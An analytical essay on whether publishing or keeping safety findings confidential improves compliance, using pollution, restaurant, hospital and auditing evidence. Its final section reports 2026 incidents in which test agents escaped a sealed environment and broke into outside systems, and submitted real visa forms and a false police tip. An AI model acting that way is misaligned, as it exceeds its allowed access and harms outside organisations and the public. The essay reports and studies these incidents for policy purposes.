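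The experiment ran from 6 May to the end of 2020. Each day software flagged plants that seemed to have broken a limit, and graduate students checked the readings without knowing which group each plant was in. Of 12,596 apparent violations, 5,366 were real. Most of the rest were false alarms, such as a monitor that kept running after production had stopped. The volunteers filed 2,941 complaints, at most one a week about any plant.

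| What volunteers did after a violation | Chance that a plant broke a limit on a given day | Equivalent days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.94% | 3.4 |
| Complained privately | 0.71% | 2.6 |
| Complained publicly | 0.36% | 1.3 |

Private complaints cut violations by about 24% and public ones by about 62%. Public complaints also lowered the average concentration of sulphur dioxide, an air pollutant, by 12.2% and a standard measure of water pollution by 3.7%. The effects of private complaints on both were much smaller and could not be distinguished from zero. These averages include the many plants that never broke a limit and so never received a complaint. Nearly all the improvement came from plants that had broken a limit in the weeks before the experiment.

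Buntaine and colleagues also varied how popular the public complaints looked. They paid a marketing company to add about ten "likes" and "shares" to half of the posts, which would otherwise have averaged less than one. Regulators replied to about 15% of the ordinary posts and were about 40% more likely to reply to the promoted ones. Their replies to promoted posts were twice as long, and they were over 60% more likely to show evidence of an inspection at the plant.

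Local regulators told the researchers that public complaints worried them because a protest about pollution could end an official's career, even though politicians wanted them to go easy on firms that provided jobs. They took a private complaint to mean that one person was unhappy, but thought others might join in a public one, especially if it showed signs of support. Officials responded more to public complaints later in their terms, when promotion was closer.

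There was less evidence for other explanations. Public complaints did not lead other citizens to file more complaints. Plants that sold directly to consumers responded no more than plants that supplied other firms, so concern for a brand probably wasn't the reason. The monitors recorded no more gaps or suspiciously low readings at plants that were the subject of complaints. Official air-quality stations, which the plants did not control, recorded slightly cleaner air in cities where more plants were in the complaint groups, although that result was only weakly significant.

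The researchers also used that comparison between cities to test whether regulators had just moved inspectors from other plants to those that drew complaints. They had put 95% of plants in the complaint groups in some cities and 70% in others. If regulators had just moved inspectors, plants outside those groups should have polluted more in the 95% cities. Violations at those plants did not differ significantly between the two kinds of city.

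### What the experiment means for a watchdog

The experiment compared raising a known fault privately with raising it publicly. In China, the private approach achieved about two fifths as much as the public one. The readings were public in all three groups, so the experiment did not test the effect of publishing the findings themselves. A watchdog with access to confidential findings faces a similar choice when it decides whether to write to the regulator or make a public statement.

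A legislature's auditor might get better results than the volunteers, who were strangers with no powers, because regulators cannot easily ignore an auditor. But threatening publicity may not be enough on its own. In some private messages, the volunteers warned that they would go to higher officials or to the newspapers. Neither warning measurably changed how regulators responded, though some of the estimates were imprecise. Regulators can easily dismiss an anonymous threat, but they might take a watchdog more seriously if it had carried out its threats before.

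Ten purchased "likes" also made inspections more likely, even though they did not reflect worse pollution. Regulators responded to public attention, which is a fair guide to danger only if the public can tell which faults are dangerous. A foul smell attracts more complaints than a corroded pipe inside a locked building. If an agency sends its few inspectors wherever publicity is greatest, it may spend more time on faults that look alarming and less on those that could kill many people.

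A small audience can be enough if it has power over the people responsible. *Non-Governmental Monitoring of Local Governments Increases Compliance with Central Mandates* (Anderson, Buntaine, Liu and Zhang, 2019) describes another randomised experiment in China, in which an outside group published ratings of how well city governments followed national rules on disclosing pollution information. Rated cities complied better within a year, and the improvement continued into the second. The ratings did not noticeably increase press or public interest in pollution, so they more likely worked by making it easier for the central government to see which cities were ignoring its rules.

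A confidential watchdog could in principle give a government the same information, but because the ratings were public, the experiment can't show whether a private list sent to Beijing would have worked as well. The experiment does help explain why warnings that higher officials would be told of a violation had so little effect in the later experiment. Every level of government could already see complaints made through the national platform, and the central government already had the monitors' data, so reporting a violation to it would have added little new information.

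### Restaurant grades and the salmonella outbreak

For many years the best-known success of publishing inspection results was Los Angeles County's restaurant grading. In 1998 the county began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their hygiene inspections in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared the county with the rest of California and credited the grades with a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning.

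Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the effect of restaurant grades on illness in Los Angeles in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, using more hospital data and separate records of illnesses that doctors must report. They no longer found that grading reduced illness. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before grading began, so illness in Los Angeles would have fallen afterwards anyway. When they ran the same analysis on other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent benefit.

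Suppose a county normally has 1,000 admissions a year, an outbreak raises them to 1,250, and the next year they fall 20%, back to 1,000. Crediting that fall to the publication of inspection results would be a mistake. If the outbreak did not reach the state's other counties, comparing the county with them makes the mistake worse, because they show no fall.

Studies of disclosure rules for dangerous industries can be misled in the same way, because legislatures often pass these rules after a disaster. Accidents are then likely to be fewer in the following years whether or not the rule has any effect. Christensen and colleagues guarded against this better than the original restaurant study did, by showing that their two groups of mines had followed similar trends for a decade and had reacted alike to an earlier disaster.

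### When inspectors become generous

Public grades also put pressure on inspectors. If an A starts at 90 points out of 100, an inspector who gives a restaurant 89 can expect an argument, and perhaps an appeal and a second visit. If many inspectors add a point to avoid this, scores will bunch at 90 or just above, with hardly any 89s, and grades will improve without any change in the kitchens.

In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Daniel Ho examined more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten American jurisdictions. In San Diego nearly every restaurant had an A, so diners learned almost nothing from the grade. In New York a good score did little to predict how clean a restaurant would be at later inspections. Disputes over grades there also took inspectors' time away from visits to places with more serious hazards.

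Grade inflation can cancel the benefits of publication even if every employee is frank. Inspectors see a fault but leave it out or understate it because the result will be public. One warning sign is scores that bunch just below or above a cutoff. A regulator can also check for inflation by sending a second inspector who hasn't seen the original score, or by comparing grades with something the inspector doesn't control, such as laboratory tests.

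Publishing the details along with the grade makes grade inflation harder to hide, since readers can check whether the faults justify the grade. But few people will read the details. The yearly water reports and the mine owners' filings relied on counts of violations, which anyone can understand and which need no cutoff between A and B. An inspector can still leave out a violation, but has less reason to when one more won't change the firm's grade.

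### Turning away the sickest patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon. Patients could then avoid bad surgeons. Surgeons had a reason to get better, but also a reason to avoid patients who were likely to die.

If a surgeon operates on 90 patients with a 1% risk of death and 10 with a 20% risk, an average of 2.9 of the 100 will die. Refusing the 10 sickest lowers the expected death rate to 1%, although the surgeon is no more skilful. The states adjusted their figures for how ill each patient was, but a surgeon may notice signs of frailty that the formula leaves out.

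Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite (2003) tested this in *Is More Information Better?*, using national records of elderly patients with heart disease. They found that the report cards made sicker patients more likely to go to hospitals suited to treating them, but also made doctors and hospitals more selective about which patients they treated. Overall, the report cards led to more spending and worse health, particularly among sicker patients. The study covered the early years, and the harm might have shrunk once the states refined their adjustments.

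An industrial firm can also choose what it tests. A laboratory that must publish the number of failed safety tests can run fewer tests or easier ones. A water supplier that must keep the share of contaminated samples below a limit can take extra samples where it expects clean water. The published number then improves because the firm has stopped looking for faults, and the firm knows less about them than it did before.

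A good result can also distract from faults that nobody measured. Raji and colleagues mention Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that advertised perfect accuracy across all demographic groups, citing a test method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. The claim was irrelevant to objections about how the company had collected its face photos, which led to legal action in the United States and Europe.

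### Who applied the pressure and who took the measurements

The cases differ most in who could make a fault expensive for the firm and who controlled the published figure.

| Published information | Who could make the firm or official suffer | Who produced the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace violations | Workers and customers | OSHA inspectors |
| Mine citations | Investors | Federal inspectors |
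| Water violations | Voters, perhaps | Mostly the supplier |
| Complaints about Chinese plants | Officials afraid of protests | Automatic monitors |
| Restaurant grades | Diners | Inspectors who had to defend each grade |
| Surgeons' death rates | Patients and the doctors who refer them | Formulas applied to patients the surgeon had chosen |

Publicity worked well where readers had leverage. Bank regulators issued more orders, and issued them sooner, once the public could read them. But employers in weakly unionised parts of the United States did not improve, even though people living near their factories could read the same press releases as people elsewhere. A published finding may not change what a firm does if it reaches only people with no vote, money or bargaining power.

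Publication also works only if the firm or official can fix the fault. Buntaine and colleagues accompanied inspectors to several Chinese plants and found that almost all the large ones already had the equipment they needed to meet the limits, but some switched it off to save energy. When complaints made them switch it back on, emissions fell within weeks, often to less than 40% of the limit. A firm that has to rebuild a cooling system can't respond that fast. It may have to shut down, raise money or wait years for a licence, and until the work is done, publication mostly exposes the weakness to customers and attackers.

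People gamed the numbers more when they had more discretion over them. A chimney's emissions monitor leaves no room for discretion unless someone tampers with it, which the Chinese government tries to prevent by watching the monitors on camera. Inspectors have some discretion, and surgeons deciding whom to treat have a great deal. Publication adds pressure to use that discretion, so results that were reported honestly while confidential may not be once they are published.

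### From common faults to rare disasters

All these studies measure harms that happen often. In the Chinese study, a plant in the untreated group broke a limit on roughly one day in 107, so the researchers had thousands of violations to compare within eight months. None of the studies shows that publicity makes a reactor meltdown, an escape of a dangerous pathogen or a bank collapse less likely.

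The mine study comes closest, since a disaster prompted the rule, but mine disasters, like reactor accidents, are too rare for a few years of records to show whether the rule reduced them. By one count, the United States had five between 2000 and 2014.

Injuries may also be a poor measure of the risk of disaster. Miners often get hurt by falling, lifting or working near machinery, while an explosion requires a build-up of gas or coal dust and something to ignite it. A company can reduce injuries by making its floors and ladders safer without improving its ventilation.

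Publicity about common faults could even raise the risk of rare ones if managers improve the published number by taking time and money from the unpublished problem. In an invented example, injuries cost a mine $5 million a year, and each year it has a 1 in 200 chance of a $1 billion disaster, which is also an expected cost of $5 million. A 13% fall in injuries saves $650,000 a year. If neglect elsewhere raises the chance of a disaster to 1 in 177, the expected loss from disasters rises by the same amount, cancelling the gain. The mine would still have about a 94% chance of going ten years without a disaster, compared with 95% before, so its published record would probably show only the fall in injuries.

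Baker and colleagues looked for a shift of this kind in drinking water. Suppliers kill microbes with chemicals that leave by-products in the water, some of which may cause cancer. Customers worry more about microbes, which make them ill at once, so a supplier might add too much disinfectant to avoid reporting a microbial violation. The researchers found no sign of this. That is reassuring, but the yearly reports listed both kinds of violation, so a supplier that did this would still have had to tell its customers about the by-products. A company that publishes its injury figures but keeps its ventilation records private has more freedom to neglect ventilation.

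The finding most likely to carry over to industries that risk catastrophe is that officials in China acted on violations they already knew about once others could see that they knew. That pressure depends only on how often an official has to make a visible decision, not on how often the harm occurs. A nuclear regulator that must publish each extension it grants for an overdue repair makes many such decisions between accidents.

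Another partial reason for optimism is that violations at Chinese plants fell especially sharply among the extreme cases, where emissions were more than double the limit. Publicity there reduced the worst violations, the kind that people elsewhere have most reason to hide. But the monitors at those plants recorded emissions accurately however high they were. Expecting the same result at a laboratory means assuming that staff will keep reporting serious spills after they learn that the reports will be published.

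For dangerous industries, the nearest equivalent to the chimney monitors is a record of how often safety barriers fail, such as when a backup generator doesn't start or an alarm is out of service. Instruments can log many of these failures, as radar logs close encounters between aircraft. Publishing the counts would put pressure on companies to reduce these failures, which can precede a disaster. How much this would reduce the risk of a disaster would depend on whether researchers can count failures of the same barriers that would fail in one.

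## Whether confidentiality makes people more candid

The argument that confidentiality makes people more candid is harder to test than the argument for publicity, because it concerns faults that go unreported. A researcher has to find faults independently and then check how many of them people reported. This is possible in hospitals, where a patient's medical record often shows an injury that nobody reported, and with industrial pollution, where a second person can measure emissions from the same chimney.

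### What American law keeps secret about medical errors

A nurse who reports giving the wrong dose may be creating evidence for a lawsuit. Congress tried to remove the fear of being sued over such reports with the *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005*, which encourages hospitals to send error reports to patient safety organisations, outside bodies that analyse errors for hospitals. Health insurers and regulators cannot run these organisations.

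If a hospital prepares a report for such an organisation and sends it there, a patient's lawyer cannot demand it, a disciplinary board cannot use it, and nobody can get it under the Freedom of Information Act. A criminal court can use it only after a judge has read it in private and found that it contains evidence of a crime and that this evidence is not reasonably available elsewhere. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses a report that identifies a hospital, patient or reporter risks a penalty of up to $10,000.

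The Act does not protect medical records, so an injured patient can still sue and use them as evidence. It forbids hospitals from firing or otherwise punishing staff for reporting in good faith, but it does not waive penalties for the error itself. NASA's scheme for pilots offers both confidentiality and leniency, so the Act is closer to a test of confidentiality alone.

### Forty reports of 293 harmful events

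The inspector general of the federal health department measured how much harm hospital staff reported (HHS OIG, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, 2012). Investigators took a random sample of 780 patients who had left hospital in October 2008 and were covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. Reviewers screened the patients' records for signs of harm, and doctors then examined 420 suspected cases. They identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient, though not always through error.

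The investigators described each event to the hospital and asked whether its incident reporting system had recorded it. Hospitals responded about 293 events, of which their systems had recorded 40, or an estimated 14%. Staff had reported only two of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient.

Hospital administrators gave these explanations, not the staff who had failed to report the events. The administrators thought that staff had not considered 62% of all the events reportable, for example because nobody had made an obvious error or because the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported. Administrators suspected that in these cases staff had been short of time or had assumed that a colleague would file the report.

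The reasons do not include fear of lawsuits or publicity. This is only weak evidence against the candour argument, because a manager has little to gain by telling federal investigators that staff are afraid. HHS OIG also acknowledges that some hospitals may have withheld reports to keep them confidential, in which case the true share was higher than 14%.

The figures still suggest a rough upper limit on the effect of fear. If fear explains every case in which staff failed to report something they usually report, it accounts for 25 of the 86 percentage points, or 29% of the unreported cases, and removing it would raise the reporting rate to about 38%. The limit would be higher if some staff called an injury "expected" because they were afraid to call it a mistake. But staff reported all the patient falls in the sample and only one of 17 catheter-related injuries. A fall is probably no less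 embarrassing for a ward than an infected catheter, so the more likely explanation is that hospitals pay more attention to falls.

### Ten years under the Act

The 14% figure describes hospitals before the Act could have had much effect. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Understanding Patient Safety Confidentiality* gives January 2009 as the effective date of the implementing rule, three months after the patients in the sample left the hospital.

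The inspector general later repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018. Hospitals responded about 266 harmful events and had captured 94 of them, or 35%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. They had missed an estimated 49%, and it was unclear whether they had captured the rest.

The increase from 14% to 35% may not be due to the Act, because the second study also counted surveillance systems that do not rely on staff reports. Hospitals had most often found the captured events by reviewing medical records or monitoring patients in real time, neither of which requires anyone to admit a mistake. The reasons for missing events had changed little. Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, and another 18% were events the hospital did not normally record.

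Fear of outsiders may matter more once a hospital has recorded an event and must decide whether to tell the government. Maxwell (2025), in *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events they had recorded, and that they reported five of those 15. Two events that they failed to report to a state had contributed to a patient's death. Maxwell thinks confusion about the rules is a likely cause. For example, one hospital decided that a patient had arrived with an infection that had developed more than three days after admission. Reluctance to tell a regulator would produce the same figures. But in the 2008 sample, hospitals had not recorded 253 of the 293 events, so they had no reports of those events to withhold.

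Interviews in HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) provide stronger evidence of fear. Some hospitals refuse to work with a patient safety organisation, or hold back reports, because they do not trust the Act to keep those reports out of court. State courts have interpreted its protections in conflicting ways, and state inspectors have sometimes asked hospitals for protected material.

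Hospitals also distrust a national database meant to pool the reports, although a contractor removes identifying details before the health department sees the data. In 2022, only three of the 44 patient safety organisations that worked with hospitals sent it data. The database received about 200,000 reports that year, while a single organisation told the investigators it collects 500,000 a year. Few organisations contribute partly because of this distrust, but also because converting reports to the required format costs money and they get little useful analysis in return.

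Confidentiality can encourage candour only among people who trust that it will be kept. After 20 years, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services judged the promise of the patient safety organisation programme "unfulfilled" nationally, though nearly all the hospitals taking part in 2019 had found it valuable. Patient advocates alleged that some hospitals send reports to these organisations to hide errors from the patients they harmed. The inspector general did not establish whether this happens.

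### The plan to publish hospital inspections

Hospitals must meet federal safety standards to receive Medicare payments, and nearly nine in ten show that they do by paying a private accreditor to inspect them. In April 2017 CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, proposed that accreditors publish their inspection reports and the hospitals' plans for correcting the faults. Accreditors would have had to publish these within 90 days of giving a hospital its report, according to Healthcare Facilities Today's *CMS drops proposal to make survey reports public* (2017).

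ProPublica's *Accreditors Can Keep Their Hospital Inspection Reports Secret, Feds Decide* describes the reaction to a federal plan to make these reports public. The Joint Commission, the largest accreditor, predicted "increased patient harm and lower quality". The Center for Improvement in Healthcare Quality, a smaller one, warned that hospitals would go back to "hiding" problems from their accreditors. Consumer groups, employers and the commission that advises Congress on Medicare supported the plan.

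CMS withdrew the proposal on 2 August, saying in *Fiscal Year (FY) 2018 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System (IPPS)* (2017) that it needed further review. The legal reason, quoted from the final rule in Healthcare Facilities Today, was that federal law bars CMS from disclosing these reports or compelling accreditors to disclose them. The agency therefore never had to decide whether publication would make hospitals less candid. Leah Binder, who led an employers' group that campaigns for safer hospitals, blamed lobbying by special interests (Binder, 2017).

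The warning that hospitals would go back to hiding problems implies that they had stopped while the reports were confidential. CMS's own checks give reason to doubt this. State inspectors who visited accredited hospitals in 2015 often found serious deficiencies that the accreditors had recently missed. In a letter to CMS, Senator Grassley's office (2017) cited a *Wall Street Journal* count of more than 30 cases in which hospitals kept full accreditation despite violations that had caused, or were likely to cause, a risk of serious injury or death.

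The hospitals may have concealed these faults, or the accreditors may have been too lenient with customers who could take their business elsewhere. The American evidence does not show which explanation is right, but an experiment in India shows how much an inspector's honesty can depend on who the customer is.

### Auditors paid by the factories

The state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions and reports the readings to the state regulator. Traditionally, the factory chose and paid the auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement over two years.

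The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. In one, 240 factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams soon repeated some of the measurements, a procedure called a back-check, so that an auditor who invented a reading might get caught. In the second year, auditors in this group also earned more for accurate readings.

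Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a mixture of soot and dust. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had complied. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people.

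Factories in the new group also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction. The regulator could close a factory or have its water and electricity cut off, and accurate readings made heavy polluters harder to miss.

Nobody published the readings from either group, so the auditors under the old arrangement already had confidentiality from the public, and it did not make them honest. Someone who favours secrecy could answer that the factories feared the regulator, and that the auditors would have told the truth in a report that only the factory could read. They might have, but the regulator would have learned nothing from a report it could not see.

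The auditors' dishonesty plainly depended on their relationship with the factory, but the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the new source of payment. Duflo and colleagues removed the auditors' need to please the factory and introduced back-checks at the same time, and both changes gave auditors less reason to lie.

The result may help explain why INPO's private inspections of American nuclear plants produced such long lists of faults. Operators fund INPO through dues to a common budget, and a plant cannot replace its evaluators with friendlier ones. Hospitals, by contrast, choose and pay their accreditor, which can give it a reason to be lenient. AI developers that pay outside evaluators can create a similar incentive.

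### When companies audit themselves

A company that audits its own compliance with environmental law may create a written record of its violations. In 1993 Oregon became the first American state to keep such audits out of court, and more than twenty states have since passed laws to encourage self-auditing. A privilege law restricts the use of the audit report as evidence. An immunity law waives some or all penalties for violations that the company promptly reports and corrects. Many states adopted both, so it is hard to tell which one changed companies' behaviour.

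EPA opposed the state privileges and relied mainly on leniency. Under its 1995 Audit Policy, the agency can waive the punitive part of the fine if a company finds a violation through an audit, reports it quickly and corrects it. It also promised not to request audit reports routinely, but the company still has to disclose the violation to EPA, which could punish it. Confidentiality is therefore unlikely to be the main reason companies report these violations.

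Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, looked for other reasons. They found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under the policy if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them, or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed.

Leniency for companies that confess works best alongside inspection, because it achieves little when a company doesn't expect an inspector to find the fault. Suppose a violation carries a fine of $100,000, or $10,000 if the company confesses. If an inspector has a 5% chance of finding it, keeping quiet costs the company an expected $5,000, which is less than confessing. At 20%, the expected cost rises to $20,000, so confessing is cheaper. In a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, more than 90% of the companies that conducted audits said one reason was to find violations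 before government inspectors did.

Companies can also disclose violations to avoid inspections. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) found that hazardous-waste facilities that disclosed a violation were less likely to be inspected later. The benefit was larger for facilities with poor records, so a company with serious problems might disclose a small one to keep inspectors away. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) found that most violations disclosed to EPA were minor, often failures to file or keep records. Regulators may therefore receive many disclosures but learn little about the faults that matter most.

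The evidence on later behaviour is more encouraging. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that facilities that disclosed violations later complied better with air pollution law, even though regulators inspected them less. In an earlier study, they found that companies were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when regulators watched them closely, and that companies with poor records were less likely to keep them.

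Khanna and Widyawati (2011) studied facilities owned by large American companies and found better compliance with air pollution rules where the company audited itself. The audits may not be the cause, since well-run companies may simply be more likely to conduct them. Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011) studied Michigan factories and found no significant long-term effect of audits on compliance with hazardous waste rules.

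None of this evidence isolates the effect of the privilege. In the disclosure studies, leniency and the threat of inspection clearly played a part in companies' decisions to report their violations to a regulator, and companies did so without any general right to keep the violations secret.

### Judges who had to guess

Where no statute protects a company's internal safety reviews, the company can ask a court to recognise a privilege for self-critical analysis. The idea dates from *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), in which a federal judge in Washington refused to make a hospital hand over the minutes of meetings where its doctors had reviewed a patient's death. The judge accepted that doctors would not criticise one another frankly if their words could be used in a malpractice suit. Some courts later protected other kinds of internal review, including companies' studies of their own hiring.

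Higher courts have been more sceptical. In 1990 the Supreme Court unanimously refused to create a privilege for universities' confidential reviews of tenure candidates, and doubted that academics would stop being frank if the reviews might be disclosed. Two years later, in *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises*, a federal appeals court ordered a cruise line to give an injured crew member the minutes of its safety committee. It reasoned that companies have good reasons to conduct routine safety reviews anyway, such as avoiding accidents and the lawsuits that follow.

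Federal courts have disagreed even about whether pilots' reports to their airlines are privileged. One in Florida recognised a limited privilege after an American Airlines crash in Colombia in 1995, but another refused to after a Comair crash in Kentucky in 2006.

The judges on both sides were mostly predicting how people would behave, with little evidence. Companies did not abolish their safety committees after the cruise line lost, which supports the appeals court's reasoning. But nobody seems to have compared minutes from before and after the ruling to see whether they became vaguer, as they would have if the candour argument is right.

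The inconsistency between courts itself discourages candour. An employee speaking at a safety meeting cannot know which court might later consider the minutes, and will probably be as cautious as if there were no privilege. The hospitals that distrust the Patient Safety Act reason in much the same way, even though they have a statute to rely on.

### How much of candour is secrecy?

No study described here varied confidentiality alone, so how much it contributes to candour is a matter of judgement. It probably matters most to individuals who could have kept quiet and whose words could get them fired or lose their employer a lawsuit. Even for them, a rule against retaliation may help as much as confidentiality, and neither helps if staff don't recognise that something has gone wrong. There is better evidence that leniency and the risk of inspection lead companies to report their own violations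 than that confidentiality does. For hired inspectors, independence from the client and the chance that someone will recheck their work seem to matter far more than confidentiality.

If this is right, a regulator that publishes findings can make up for some of the lost candour in other ways. In the invented figures used earlier, the safety gain was 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45 under publication and 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40 under confidentiality. Suppose better training, penalty waivers and back-checks raise recording by ten percentage points under either policy. Because firms are more likely to fix a recorded fault under publication, the gain there rises to 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54, while the gain under confidentiality rises only to 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45.

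Penalty waivers could also lower the repair rate if firms came to see them as permission to leave faults alone. EPA's policy guards against this by requiring companies to correct a violation before they get the full benefit. The Patient Safety Act has no such condition, so hospitals can keep an error report secret whether or not they change anything. The inspector general had enough information on 48 captured events from 2018. Hospitals had investigated 17 of them and made improvements after 11.

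## AI incidents and who is told about them

If hospital staff don't report an injury, an outside reviewer may still find it in the patient's chart. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is the log of what it did during a test, which usually only the developer can read. In 2026 developers learned from such logs, and sometimes from outsiders, that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers or sent them false information. American law mostly let the companies decide whom to tell. By November three US states had passed reporting laws, and the US and Australian federal governments were considering their own.

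Most of these incidents involved agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers test what an agent can do by giving it a computer and a goal. Some tests allow access to the internet, and others run in an environment that is supposed to be sealed off from it.

### From the event to the announcement

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of a sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that they broke into several other computers on the way, over five days. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack on Hugging Face itself to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

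*Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, a UA.News article relaying a report in The Guardian, says that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website in June and also reached three other systems. The website has statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the incident in August and told the government in mid-September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the effect on privacy minor and said that the agent did not appear to have obtained anyone's personal data.

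The other two incidents involved Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. The department received 20 incomplete visa applications, 19 in August and one in May, and processed none of them. MeriTalk, citing The New York Times, places all of them in 2026. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the 19 to August 2025, which would mean they went unnoticed for more than a year, but this is probably a mistake.

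On 18 July another Claude model, in a test that used randomly chosen websites, visited one that collects tips about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. It submitted a false tip claiming to have seen someone matching a description near the scene. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that the model's instructions ruled out creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly forbid submitting forms. The website's spam filter stopped the tip before any detective saw it.

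| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the affected organisation knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, from its own checks | 16 July, and 21 July for OpenAI's role |
| Medicare website | June | August | Mid-September | September |
| Visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |
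| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

The Philadelphia police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to tell the police. OpenAI knew about the Medicare website incident for at least two weeks, and perhaps more than six, before it told the Australian government. A deadline for notifying victims would have shortened OpenAI's delay but done little about Anthropic's, because nearly all of that delay was in detection.

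Of the four incidents, the Hugging Face break-in became public fastest and was the only one the victim detected. Philadelphia's spam filter had caught the false tip, but spam filters catch many messages, and nobody had reason to think this one came from an AI developer's test.

Anthropic's October report did not name the organisations affected. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* says that some of them had asked not to be named. The police and the State Department identified themselves. Arguments for secrecy usually concern the people who made the mistake, but here some of the victims wanted it too, perhaps because publishing an incident can draw attention to a weak website.

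### How one announcement led to others

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, according to Fortune (2026), and found three in which Claude had got into the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which encouraged other developers to do the same.

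The American workplace regulator's press releases had a similar effect, improving safety at factories they did not mention. Anthropic's search is a single case, and the company might have done it anyway. But the logs had existed for months, and Anthropic searched them within nine days of a competitor's embarrassment.

SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic's first search missed a separate batch of transcripts, which the company found in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that was investigating the incidents. That batch contained a fourth break-in, from January, which Anthropic disclosed in September. Anthropic then extended the search to less serious events and to tests that deliberately allowed internet access, and found the incidents it announced in October.

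Anthropic found the fourth case because it was preparing to hand its records to an outsider. It would be hard to say the company was hiding the case, but the discovery shows how much a developer can miss in its own logs.

Members of Congress also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, a company involved in the tests, had seen unusual activity before 23 July, and whether anyone had been responsible for checking the network logs. They had asked this on 10 August and repeated the question in a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, saying that Anthropic had not answered. Members can embarrass a company with such a letter, but they cannot use it to compel an answer.

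### The 70-day figure

The most quoted figure for the delay in disclosing AI incidents comes from Manifold Security, which sells security for AI systems. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the company had listed 59 public incidents by 30 October, covering July 2025 to September 2026. The median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version.

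A vendor has an interest in making the problem look large, but this method may well understate the delay in disclosure, because it leaves out incidents that are still secret. Suppose ten incidents happen on the same day and companies disclose one every 30 days. After 150 days, five are public, with a median delay of 90 days. When all ten are public, the median is 165 days.

Counts of incidents also differ by source. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of another security company writes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases between July and October. He puts the likely total at more than 80, but that figure is his own tally. He also counts 84 days between the break-in at the Medicare website and OpenAI's notice to Australia, which fits the dates the government gave.

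### What companies must report

No general federal law requires an American developer to disclose dangerous behaviour by its models. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, an explainer from September, lists the laws that might apply in particular cases. Every state requires companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, though that rule mainly covers intrusions into the company's own systems. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads consumers about safety.

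State and European rules go further.

| Rule | What a developer must report | To whom and how fast | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents", mostly involving death, injury or catastrophe | State emergency office within 15 days of discovery, or an authority within 24 hours if lives are at risk | Safety frameworks, reports on new models and, from 2027, yearly anonymised information on incidents |
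| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | The state, within 72 hours | Safety frameworks and reports on models |
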